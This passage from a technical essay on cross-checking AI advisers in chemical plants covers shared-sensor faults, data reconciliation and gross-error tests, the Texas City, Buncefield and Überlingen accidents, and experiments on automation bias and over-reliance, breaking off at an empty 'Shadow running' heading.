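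The historian can add errors of its own. If it stores a new temperature only when the reading has moved by 2 degrees since the last stored value, both tools may use a temperature that is almost 2 degrees out. This compression also removes the small fluctuations that distinguish a working sensor from a stuck one, so the two sensors can leave the same flat line in the records. If the link from the control system fails, both tools may go on using the last stored value for hours.

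Laboratory results reach both tools late. Suppose that, for an inlet temperature of 356 °C, the heat balance forecasts that the stream will leave the invented reactor at 396 °C and the AI adviser forecasts 391 °C. Just afterwards, a feed with 10% more reactant enters the reactor, and the laboratory reports the change two hours later. If the heat released rises in proportion, the reaction will release 2,310 kilowatts instead of the 2,100 in the heat balance. After the walls lose 100 kilowatts, the stream will warm by 44.2 degrees and leave at 400.2 °C, just above the alarm. Until the laboratory reports the change, both forecasts stay the same and the gap between them is still 5 degrees.

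The richer feed is an unmeasured disturbance until the result arrives. Other disturbances, such as an impurity that no instrument at the plant measures, never appear in the data. Someone who falsified the shared data could also mislead both tools.

### Why the gap hardly moves

The effect of a sensor error on a forecast depends on the tool's sensitivity to that sensor, meaning how many degrees the forecast changes when the reading changes by one degree. If the sensor is wrong by b degrees and the two tools have sensitivities k₁ and k₂, then, for small errors:

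error in forecast 1 = k₁ × b

error in forecast 2 = k₂ × b

change in the gap = (k₁ − k₂) × b

In a hypothetical case, two tools share a sensor that is wrong by 10 °C, and their forecasts have sensitivities of 0.9 and 1.0 to its reading. The sensor error makes the forecasts wrong by 9 and 10 °C but changes the gap between them by only 1 °C.

A sensor error can also make the forecasts more reassuring. With correct readings, the tools at the hotter invented reactor forecast 412 and 418 °C. If those tools have these sensitivities and their shared inlet sensor reads 10 degrees low, they will forecast 403 and 408 °C. The operator will see two safer-looking forecasts that agree slightly better than before. The gap between them normally varies with a standard deviation of about 3.6 degrees, so a 1-degree change would not stand out.

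Making both tools more accurate does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Two good models of the reactor should have nearly the same sensitivity to inlet temperature, because both approximate the same true response. The closer their sensitivities, the less a faulty inlet sensor changes the difference between their outputs. Comparing a good model with a crude one might reveal the fault more readily, but it would also raise more false alarms.

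Checking forecasts against later readings may not reveal the fault either. If the outlet sensor reads 10 degrees low and engineers have tuned both tools to its readings, the forecasts will match the recorded temperatures even though the stream is 10 degrees hotter.

### Spare measurements and data reconciliation

The same data can still expose a fault if they contain more measurements than the plant's balances need. For example, when one stream splits into two in steady operation, the inflow equals the total outflow, so any two of the three flows determine the third. With two meters, engineers can calculate the missing flow but can't check it. With a third meter they can, and if its reading doesn't fit the other two, at least one reading is wrong or the pipe is leaking.

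Because every meter has some random error, the three readings will never balance exactly. Data reconciliation adjusts them until they do, changing each as little as possible and changing the more precise ones least. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, describe the usual method as weighted least squares under constraints. When the meters' errors are unrelated, it chooses the adjusted values that minimise:

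sum of (reading − adjusted value)² ÷ (meter's standard deviation)²

subject to the condition that the adjusted values satisfy every balance.

In an invented example, the meter on the incoming stream reads 100 and the meters on the two branches read 60 and 35, each with a standard deviation of 1. The imbalance is 100 − 60 − 35 = 5. Because the meters are equally precise, the method divides the imbalance equally among them and gives 98.33, 61.67 and 36.67.

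A chi-squared test then shows whether random errors could plausibly explain an imbalance this large. The imbalance combines three random errors, each with a variance of 1, so its variance is 3:

test statistic = 5² ÷ 3 = 8.33

With one balance and no faults, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 8.33 or higher would occur by chance about four times in a thousand, so engineers should look for a fault.

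For a whole plant, engineers put the readings in a list y, their error variances and covariances in a matrix Σ, and the coefficients of the balances in a matrix C. For the split stream, C is (1, −1, −1). The imbalances are w = Cy, if the balances contain no fixed terms, and the general formulas are:

adjusted values = y − ΣCᵀ(CΣCᵀ)⁻¹w

test statistic = wᵀ(CΣCᵀ)⁻¹w

The 5% limit depends on how many independent balances remain after engineers eliminate the unmeasured flows. Engineers calculate the statistic from the imbalances alone, so they can run the test before they adjust anything.

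The test finds large faults more reliably than small ones. In the invented example, an imbalance fails only if it exceeds 3.4 units. A meter that reads 5 units too low would fail the test about 82% of the time, and one that reads 2 units too low, only about 21%. The result also depends on knowing the meters' precision. If their true standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the example's imbalance would give a statistic of 2.08 and pass.

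The balance also depends on steady operation. During a start-up, more may flow into a vessel than out of it without any fault, because the vessel is filling. The balance then has to include the change in the vessel's contents.

Even a few redundant measurements can be useful. Han, Shah and colleagues used this kind of analysis on the stock of caustic at a pulp and paper company's plant. It correctly identified sensor calibration errors in past data, although the plant had few redundant instruments.

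### Which meter is wrong?

The split stream's single balance is not enough to identify the faulty meter. The incoming meter could be reading 5 too high, or either branch meter 5 too low. The method adjusts all three by the same amount, so the adjustments don't show which meter is wrong. Bagajewicz's *Data Reconciliation and Instrumentation Upgrade. Overview and Challenges* gives a similar example of a unit with one stream in and one out, whose meters read 100 and 95. A leak of 5 units fits those readings as well as a fault in either meter does.

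Another meter can resolve the question. Suppose engineers install a second meter on the smaller branch, with the same precision, and it reads 40. There are now two balances, and the test statistic for all four meters is 15, above the 5% limit of 5.99. Engineers can then leave out one meter at a time and repeat the test on the other three, for which the limit is 3.84.

| Meter left out | Statistic for the other three |
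|---|---|
| Incoming stream (100) | 12.5 |
| Larger branch (60) | 12.5 |
| Smaller branch, original meter (35) | 0 |
| Smaller branch, new meter (40) | 8.33 |

The original meter on the smaller branch is the only one whose omission makes the other readings consistent. That is good evidence that this meter is wrong, but not proof, because the same four readings would result if the larger branch's meter read 5 too low and the new meter read 5 too high.

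In a larger plant there are many such combinations. In another of Bagajewicz's examples, material circulates through three meters that read 18, 4 and 7. For the balances to hold, the last two flows must be equal and the first must be 12 larger than each of them. Any two of the three meters could be at fault, so the recirculating flow could be 6, 7 or 4. No statistical test on these readings can distinguish between the three explanations, because they all fit equally well.

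Tamhane and Mah warn that the usual search can also go wrong, because the group of meters whose removal best restores the balance may include sound meters and miss faulty ones. In the early 2000s, Bagajewicz judged that commercial software handled gross errors poorly. It mostly removed one suspect meter at a time and considered only faulty meters, not leaks. Later packages may be better, but they cannot recover information that the readings do not contain.

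Errors that satisfy every balance stay hidden. If the true flows are 100, 60 and 40 and all three meters read 10% low because someone entered the wrong density for the liquid, the readings will be 90, 54 and 36, which still balance. In the matrix notation, if C times the errors is zero, the errors leave the imbalances unchanged.

Some meters also have no spare measurement to check them. Tamhane and Mah analyse a network with ten measured and six unmeasured flows. They eliminate the unmeasured flows by merging the units that those flows connect. One of the measured flows then disappears from the balances, so the method could never expose a fault in its meter. Three of the unmeasured flows form a closed loop, and the balances cannot determine them.

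Reconciliation can even spread a fault. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) explains that the method assumes there are no systematic errors and that any remaining ones will bias the reconciled values. In the split stream, suppose the true flows are 100, 60 and 40 and only the smaller branch's meter is wrong. Reconciliation reduces that meter's error from 5 to 3.33 but adds an error of 1.67 to each of the two correct readings. If both tools read the reconciled values, they will share three wrong inputs instead of one. A plant should therefore show operators when the test has failed rather than pass on adjusted numbers that appear to balance.

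### Ways to get a separate reading

If the balances have no spare measurement, the plant needs another source of information. The nine security agencies advise validating AI output with alternative sensors, which addresses this problem, but a second sensor is only one option.

| Source | Faults it can expose | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor at the same point | Bias or sticking in the original sensor | Both sensors may have the same calibration mistake or poor maintenance |
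| Reading taken by a person at the equipment | Sensor faults, wrong labels and stale historian values | People take readings only occasionally, and the local gauge may be broken |
| Laboratory sample | Errors in composition and some unmeasured disturbances | The result arrives late and applies only to the time of the sample |
| Conventional tool fed by other instruments | Input faults that noticeably change the AI adviser's forecast | Both sets of instruments may miss the same disturbance |

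The derivation shows that feeding the conventional tool from other instruments works so well because the tool's sensitivity to the faulty sensor falls to zero. In the invented case, the 10-degree error then moves the gap by 9 degrees instead of 1. Separate sensors make the gap noisier, because their random errors no longer cancel. If each sensor has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the spread of the gap at the hotter reactor rises from about 3.6 to 3.9 degrees. The fault still moves the gap by about 2.3 times its usual spread, compared with 0.3 times when the tools share a sensor.

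A plant rarely needs to duplicate every instrument. It can start with those that no balance can check and whose errors would substantially change both forecasts.

The first invented reactor's inlet sensor is one of these. The heat balance uses both the inlet and outlet temperatures to calculate the heat released, so no spare measurement remains. Suppose the sensor reads 350 °C but the feed is really at 360 °C. With the outlet at 385 °C, the balance gives a net heat of 1,750 kilowatts when the true figure is 1,250. Engineers could not detect this error from the temperature data, but a laboratory analysis of the product could show how much reactant the reaction has used up, and therefore how much heat it has released. If that came to 1,350 kilowatts and the walls lost 100, the net heat would be 1,250. The 500-kilowatt difference would match a 10-degree temperature error, but engineers would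 still have to find out whether a thermometer, the flow meter or the heat-loss figure was wrong.

### Texas City

In two well-documented accidents from 2005, people relied on faulty level readings that any advisory software using the same data would also have accepted. Neither accident involved a comparison between an AI adviser and a conventional tool.

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a 52-metre-tall distillation tower while starting it up. Flammable liquid escaped, and the explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

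The level transmitter covered only about 1.5 metres near the bottom of the tower. It measured the liquid's buoyant force on a submerged body, so its reading depended on the liquid's density. Once the liquid covered the body completely, the reading stopped rising with the level, and it fell as the liquid grew hotter and less dense. The CSB found that the transmitter's calibration was wrong for the liquid at its operating temperature, and that nobody had updated the instrument's data sheet since 1975, when the tower was part of a different process.

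| Time | Level according to the transmitter | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% of its span (2.6 metres) | 20 metres |
| 11:50 | 88% (2.6 metres) | 30 metres |
| 12:42 | 80% (2.4 metres) | 43 metres |
| 13:04 | 78% (2.4 metres) | 48 metres |

The operator at the control board expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the falling reading looked normal. An AI adviser trained on earlier start-ups might well have learned the same pattern. If a conventional program had taken its level from the same transmitter, both tools would have indicated no danger of overfilling.

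Yet the control system also held data that could have exposed the fault. At 10:10, about 20,000 barrels a day were flowing into the tower. The outflow meter read 4,100, although the operator knew that the outlet valve was shut and CSB concluded that probably nothing was leaving. Even with the faulty outflow reading, a simple balance would have shown the tower gaining 15,900 barrels a day. If the inflow stayed constant, the calculated gain would have reached almost 1,900 barrels (about 300,000 litres) by 12:59, when liquid began to leave. The balance would have understated the gain by about a fifth, but it would have shown the tower filling while the transmitter's reading fell.

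No one saw this comparison because the inflow and outflow appeared on different screens and the system did not calculate a balance. The start-up procedure did not include the calculation either. CSB notes that investigators had found the same weakness after explosions and fires at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. According to CSB, HSE then recommended displays with a process overview and, where appropriate, balance summaries. After Texas City, CSB recommended that BP give distillation towers several level indicators and show their material balances clearly on the control screens.

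It is harder to say whether a balance would have prevented the accident. The operator did not know that the night shift had already filled the other equipment, and could have assumed that the first few hundred barrels had gone there. The balance would also have had to cover the whole start-up, because comparing current flows would have become misleading near the end. By 13:04, more liquid was leaving the tower than entering it, but the level kept rising because the liquid was expanding as it heated. Ten minutes later, it overflowed into the pipe at the top. A running total could have warned the operator hours earlier, when there was still time to stop the feed.

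The refinery's other ways of checking the level did not work. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded during the night, when the liquid passed about 2.4 metres. Worn and misaligned parts probably stopped it from sounding, and its silence helped convince the operator that the transmitter was right. The sight glass, a window for reading the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for years.

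These failures were partly linked. Leaking isolation valves had kept technicians from removing the transmitter for repair, and probably from cleaning the sight glass, which they needed to calibrate the level instruments properly. Leaks in the high-level alarm's own isolation valves prevented further repairs to the alarm. BP replaced the valves for the transmitter and sight glass before the start-up but did not repair the instruments. A second transmitter of the same type would have added little protection if technicians had calibrated it for the same wrong density. A laboratory sample could have supplied the right density for the calibration, but it could not have shown how full the tower was.

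### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. At 03:05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck, so the displayed level stopped rising while petrol kept flowing in. The tank began to overflow by 05:37, more than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour exploded just after 06:01. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The fullest account is *Buncefield*, by HSE and the Environment Agency, which together formed the Competent Authority regulating major accident hazards in England and Wales.

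The gauge fed three alarms, set at successively higher levels. Each could sound only if the gauge's reading rose, so the stuck gauge disabled all three. The control room supervisors relied on these alarms and had no other warning. With the gauge stuck, a conventional estimate of the time left until the tank was full would have used a rate of rise of zero and forecast that the tank would never fill. An AI adviser that relied on the gauge would probably have reached the same conclusion.

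The delivery rate could have shown that the gauge was stuck. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the tank should have been full by 05:20, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). It therefore had room for about 1,240 cubic metres when the gauge stuck. Ten minutes later, more than 90 cubic metres should have arrived, about 1.5% of the tank's capacity, with no change in the displayed level. Later versions of the gauge system could sound an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed.

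But the supervisors did not have the live data to do this calculation. Operators elsewhere controlled the pipeline, and the supervisors in the depot's control room could judge its flow rate only by how quickly the tank filled, which they read from the same gauge. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. At the higher rate, the space left at 03:05 would have filled in less than an hour and a half instead of two and a quarter hours. The Competent Authority also found evidence that the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank, so even a correct calculation might have been for the wrong tank.

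Supervisors had earlier brought a small alarm clock into the control room and sometimes used it as a reminder that a tank was nearly full. The clock was crude, but it would still ring when the gauge stuck. It would have been a useful conventional check with a reliable flow rate and a correct record of which tank was filling, but without them a change in the flow would have made it ring too late.

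The tank also had a separate high-level switch, which did not use the gauge's reading and should have sounded an alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installer thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off, so the switch could not work. People in the area noticed the vapour cloud and raised the alarm only after the tank had overflowed, when a field observation could no longer prevent the release.

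The switch measured the level separately from the gauge, but the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and neither the contractor nor the depot established why. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and they did not always record the fault. As the gauge became less reliable, the depot depended more on the switch, which nobody there knew how to leave in working order.

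Testing a backup is therefore not enough if the test skips a function the backup depends on. At Texas City, the drum that received the tower's overflow had a high-level alarm, which technicians regularly tested by pushing up its float with a rod. The alarm could pass this test with a hole in its float, and on the day of the accident it did not sound in time to warn anyone. Raising the liquid level in the alarm's chamber, as the manufacturer recommended, would have tested whether the float rose with the liquid.

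## How operators handle two sources of advice

In the invented reactor, the AI adviser and the heat balance predict outlet temperatures 5 °C apart for an inlet at 356 °C. At least one forecast is wrong, and both may be. In the time the process allows, the operator has to work out which tool to believe or find an action that is safe whichever is right.

That time depends on what the advice is for. Here the aim is to make more product, so the operator can leave the inlet at 350 °C while an engineer investigates. By the AI adviser's forecast, the plant makes 2 tonnes less product for each hour of waiting. The operator has much less time in the earlier example of a rising outlet temperature, where the alarm is 18 minutes away. That is long enough for a hand calculation and a reading at the equipment, but not for a laboratory result that takes two hours.

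### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers measure over-reliance on an AI as the share of its wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that they reject. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence themselves.

A second source can reduce over-reliance by giving the operator a reason to doubt the AI, but the operator may then also doubt the AI when it is right. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, measured both effects in experiments with online workers. In one experiment, 428 workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw the answers of an AI that judged 15 of the 20 reviews correctly. Three of the four groups also saw another worker's answer to each review, and how often those answers matched the AI's varied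 by group.

The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The accuracy figures follow from the agreement rates that Lu and colleagues published.

| Second opinion matched the AI | Second opinion was right | Fall in over-reliance | Rise in under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% of the time | 72% of the time | 0.26 | 0.14 |
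| 51% | 52% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 42% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The workers' overall accuracy did not change significantly. In the group whose second opinions matched the AI most often, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Those changes cancel out if the AI is right about two-thirds of the time. Lu and colleagues point out that the tradeoff gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate, because workers have fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to reject.

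Suppose the same changes applied to an AI adviser that is right 95% of the time. In 1,000 recommendations, the operator would follow about 6 fewer wrong ones and reject about 58 more right ones. A second opinion would then be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did almost ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That is plausible in a plant. If the reactor loses 2 tonnes of product when the operator rejects right advice and 720 tonnes in a one-day shutdown, the second opinion is worthwhile if at least one in 37 of the wrong recommendations would have caused a shutdown.

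The percentages probably don't apply to a control room. The median worker spent 176 seconds on the whole task, which included 20 reviews of at least 280 words each, so most workers can't have read the reviews properly and were largely comparing one label with another. The second opinions were also less accurate than the AI, and the worst were less accurate than a coin toss. An operator with a well-kept heat balance and time to check its inputs has much more evidence to judge by.

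In another experiment, with 516 workers, Lu and colleagues told some people that the second opinions came from another worker and told others that the same opinions came from a second AI. The label did not detectably change how much people relied on the first AI. Plants therefore can't assume that operators will give less weight to a second opinion because it comes from a similar AI, even though agreement between similar AIs is weaker evidence.

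### When the second source is a person

Earlier research examined whether having a colleague protects people from automation bias. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not alert them to it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

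In one experiment, 80 students worked through 100 events on a simplified flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. On average, those with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they responded correctly to more of the 100 events, 89 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right.

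Skitka then gave the same kind of task to 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, and the pairs did no better. Crews of one or two averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they had to verify. Only training about the two kinds of error helped, cutting commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but it had no effect on omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick appear to have published this experiment as *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

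With only 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of half an error. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do. More importantly, both students watched the same screen and received the same wrong instructions, whereas a heat balance adds a separate calculation. The result is therefore better evidence against relying on a second person than against using a second tool.

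Trained people make these errors too. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA study in which two-pilot crews still showed automation bias, though it had no solo pilots for comparison. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This link was found only in a later analysis, so careful pilots may have been more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there, which is a reason to log operators' checks instead of asking about them afterwards.

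### A simulated control room

Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino and their partners came closer to real operating conditions by simulating a formaldehyde plant with 80 different alarms. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, trained for an hour and then handled three faults. Some had only written procedures, on paper or on screen. One group had the on-screen procedures and an AI that diagnosed the fault and suggested what to do.

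*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compares 47 graduate students who used on-screen procedures with or without the AI, apparently two of the same groups. The students with the AI reacted faster, restored the plant sooner, followed the prescribed control actions more accurately and reported a lower workload. But the consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups. The AI also helped less when a fault set off many alarms at once, because the students followed its suggestions less precisely and reported a higher workload.

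The students with the AI also scored lower on situational awareness, their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. But the paper's abstract reports an increase, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The main comparison is a chart of rescaled averages, which makes the size of the differences hard to judge. The paper reports groups of 23 and 25 students, 48 in total.

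Amazu and colleagues watched people trying to follow the AI and the written procedure together. Although the AI mostly repeated the procedure in a shorter form, some participants thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. Two tools can therefore seem to disagree because they use different names, units or sequences of steps. Engineers can prevent much of this confusion by giving both answers in the same terms, such as the outlet temperature at 15:00.

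None of these experiments tested a group of working plant operators. Experienced operators might spot a bad recommendation sooner than students, but they might also trust a familiar procedure or an old model too much.

### Why precedence must be settled beforehand

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency BFU, describes what followed. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Moments later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. One member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out the instruction to climb, and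 another replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's crew received the TCAS instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart vertically.

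Nobody involved could resolve this in time. The controller was working alone at two workstations whose radar screens had different scales. The telephone system had a fault, and the usual visual warning of conflicts was unavailable. He could not see what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but he missed the message because a call from another aircraft overlapped it. The BFU noted that pilots have no better basis for such a decision than TCAS itself.

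BFU found that the rules on which instruction pilots should follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, pilots under US regulations were to follow TCAS over a controller, while the international rules did not address the question. Seventeen months before the collision, two Japanese airliners had nearly collided after a controller contradicted TCAS. BFU's report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, says the design of TCAS allows no response to its instruction other than following it.

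Neither of the conflicting sources at Überlingen was an AI adviser. TCAS is more like a plant's safety system than its advisory software, because it has one narrow task and serves as a last line of defence, so the rule that pilots should always follow it is no reason to always follow an AI adviser. Plant operators also often have minutes or hours to respond and can keep the present settings while someone investigates, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Keeping the present settings is not always safe, though, for example when a reaction is running away.

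In a plant, one operator usually decides, but the work can be split between people, as it was between the two crews. Suppose a tank is close to overflowing, and one tool recommends cutting the flow into it while the other recommends pumping more out. Either action alone would solve the problem, but if the control room takes one and a field operator takes the other, the tank may run empty and damage the pump. The plant needs to decide in advance which tool's advice both people will follow.

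### What the operator sees, and when

The simplest display shows both answers at once. Three more of Skitka's experiments, with 70, 69 and 61 students, suggest that this can prevent automation bias. The students imagined themselves in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power station where a computer and the gauges contradicted each other. They saw both answers together, with how often each source was right. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and in the aircraft case they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Participants who made commission errors in the simulator therefore probably didn't look at the gauges, rather than seeing them and discounting them. A display that shows both forecasts should include each tool's track record for the same kind of question.

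The students showed a different bias in the imagined power station, where about 68% of choices favoured shutting the reactor down, whichever source recommended it. Skitka interprets this as a preference for action, though shutting down was also the cautious choice. If two tools at a real plant disagreed about a shutdown, operators might lean towards the one that recommended it. A tool that raised many false warnings could then cause unnecessary stops. The students had no other work and no time pressure, so the study tested the side-by-side display under easy conditions.

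Showing the conventional answer first would let the operator see that 356 °C is only 4 degrees from the alarm before seeing the AI adviser's 391 °C, which leaves a wider margin. This order makes sense for advice that takes the plant close to a limit. But the operator may stick with the first number, which is a problem if the heat balance is out of date. None of the experiments here tested this order.

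Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators judge the situation themselves before they see the AI's suggestion, and open it only if they need it. An operator who has already estimated 395 °C has a third figure to compare with the two forecasts, and may notice an error that both tools share. However, this delays the AI's advice. The AI in the Torino simulator sometimes identified a developing fault before the first alarm, and hiding its advice would have lost that early warning. Estimating first therefore suits routine changes of settings better than fast-moving faults.

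A display could also stay blank unless the tools disagree. This gives the operator the least to read, but a blank display could mean that the tools agree, that the conventional tool failed to calculate, or that both tools are reading the same stuck sensor. In Skitka's study, students who had an aid to announce events missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without the aid did. Operators could come to depend on a disagreement flag in the same way. The display should at least show whether the tools agreed or were never compared.

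Lu and colleagues also tested an optional second opinion with 336 workers, some of whom could request one by pressing a button. Only 34% to 39% of those workers ever did. Under-reliance rose in the groups with the button, and over-reliance did not fall significantly. The results looked better among 31 people who had requested opinions that usually matched the AI's. They accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people who had no button, and did not reject significantly more right ones. But these people had chosen to ask, and they asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong. If a plant makes its cross-check optional, operators will probably skip it sometimes when they need it.

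Abbas and colleagues propose settling some disagreements before the operator sees them. In their design, a probabilistic model built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations calculates a range for a control setting, and a learned model recommends an exact value. If the value falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. This removes a confusing choice during an emergency but hides the disagreement, so engineers would need to review those cases later in case the range was wrong.

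### Alarm load, skill and false reassurance

Each disagreement flag takes operators' attention away from the plant's other alarms. With the invented threshold of 2 used earlier, 1,000 recommendations a year would produce about 59 flags, 45 of them false. That is a light load of about one flag a week. If the AI adviser made a new recommendation every five minutes, the same error rates would produce about 13 false flags a day. In both cases about three in four flags would be false, so operators might learn to dismiss them all.

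Flags would also tend to arrive together, because the tools are most likely to disagree when the plant is behaving unusually. In the most difficult Torino fault, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed it because the other alarms kept distracting them. Colour-coding alarms by priority helped in that simulator, since people without it took longer to respond and opened more screens than they needed. A disagreement about a routine setting should therefore have a low priority during an upset, or wait until the upset is over.

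The experiments can't show whether operators lose skill over the years, because no task took more than a few hours. There is still good reason to worry, because an operator who always receives two finished forecasts has little need to estimate a temperature and may be unable to do so when both tools are wrong. At Texas City and Buncefield, the people on duty needed to notice that a displayed level could not be right. A conventional tool may help preserve that ability if it shows its working, such as the heat released and the resulting temperature rise, and if operators regularly make their own estimate before looking at the tool's.

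Agreement between the two sources could also make operators less watchful. Lu and colleagues looked for this effect and found that a matching second opinion did not make workers more likely to accept the AI's answer. In the first experiment, workers accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers even when the second opinion matched. But those workers saw frequent disagreements and had no record of how accurate either source was. An operator who has seen two tools agree hundreds of times, usually correctly, has far more reason to stop checking.

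Skitka also found that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. If operators expect the cross-check to catch mistakes, they may examine the AI's advice less closely than they would without it.

### More work than safety?

A plant manager could reasonably conclude that a second adviser isn't worth having. Second opinions did not make the workers in Lu and colleagues' experiments more accurate, and in the 516-person experiment they made two of the four second-opinion groups less accurate. In the first experiment, second opinions also slowed workers down unless they usually matched the AI's answers. Two sources that gave much the same information confused some of the Torino participants. Most flags would be false, and they would come when the operator was busiest. The plant also already has alarms and an automatic safety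 system, which work without anyone comparing forecasts.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but following bad advice near a limit may shut down a plant, while rejecting good advice may lose some product. Lu and colleagues suggest that second opinions are most useful where avoiding over-reliance matters most. The second opinions in their study were also much poorer than a maintained physical model, and the workers who received them could not investigate a disagreement by checking a sensor or waiting for a laboratory result.

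The workload also depends on which advice the plant checks. Engineers could compare only the recommendations that would bring the process close to a limit or into conditions in which it has rarely run. If the two sources disagree about such a recommendation and the change is routine, the operator can leave the setting alone, which takes almost no effort.

That reply is convincing for planned changes, such as raising the reactor's inlet temperature to 356 °C. It is much weaker for a fault that develops in minutes and sets off dozens of alarms, because the operator has no time to investigate and may not be able to leave the settings as they are. In such a fault, a second opinion could do more harm than good if there is no agreed rule for which source to follow.

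## When the check can be relied on, and how to run it

A cross-check deserves some trust if the conventional tool is maintained and valid for the plant's present conditions, the operator has time to compare the answers, and the tool's critical inputs are either separate from the AI adviser's or independently verified. A plant can test each of these requirements in advance. If one isn't met, the display should mark the advice as unchecked.

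### Testing the conditions

Engineers can define where a conventional tool is valid by listing the feed flows, temperatures and catalyst ages at which they have compared its forecasts with measurements. Software can mark the check as unavailable outside that range. Engineers can test the tool by having it forecast the effects of the last ten or so inlet temperature changes, using only the data available before each one. This is a better test than whether the tool matches the plant's present state. The invented reactor's heat balance, for example, always matches the present inlet and outlet temperatures because it uses them to calculate the heat released.

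Engineers can test whether a shared sensor would defeat the check by adding 10 degrees to the sensor's readings in a copy of the process data and running both tools on the copy. In the earlier example, this error changed the gap between the tools by 9 degrees when they had separate sensors and by only 1 degree when they shared one. If the gap hardly changes, the operator needs a separate reading before relying on the tools' agreement.

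The operator also has to finish the comparison before the process reaches a limit. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, a reflux pump returns liquid to the top of the distillation column. If the pump fails and nobody acts, the plant stops in about 7 minutes. Their monitor took 2 minutes to confirm this fault. With the language model Mistral 7B, proposing an action and testing it on the digital twin took almost 7 minutes on average, so a real plant would probably have stopped first. With GPT-5 nano, this took about 2 minutes, which would leave about 3 minutes for the action to work. A written rule to start the spare pump would be quicker than either model.

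The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC) make a similar distinction in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They sort AI systems into four regions by how much autonomy they have and how serious their failure would be. In region three, a failure could significantly affect safety or security, but people can verify the output before acting on it. The regulators still want a robust verification process, because an unnoticed error could do serious harm. In region four, verification may be technically possible but not within a reasonable time. The AI then has to work properly, or more robust systems have to limit the damage if it fails.

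The paper's distinction is useful outside nuclear power, though the paper is neither a set of requirements nor official guidance. The same AI adviser can fall into either category, depending on whether its advice concerns a planned change or a fast-moving fault.

Maintenance is the easiest condition to test. The plant should be able to name the engineer responsible for the conventional tool, the date the tool was last compared with measurements, and the events that require a new comparison. For the heat balance, those events would include a new catalyst or a replaced flow meter.

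### Shadow running

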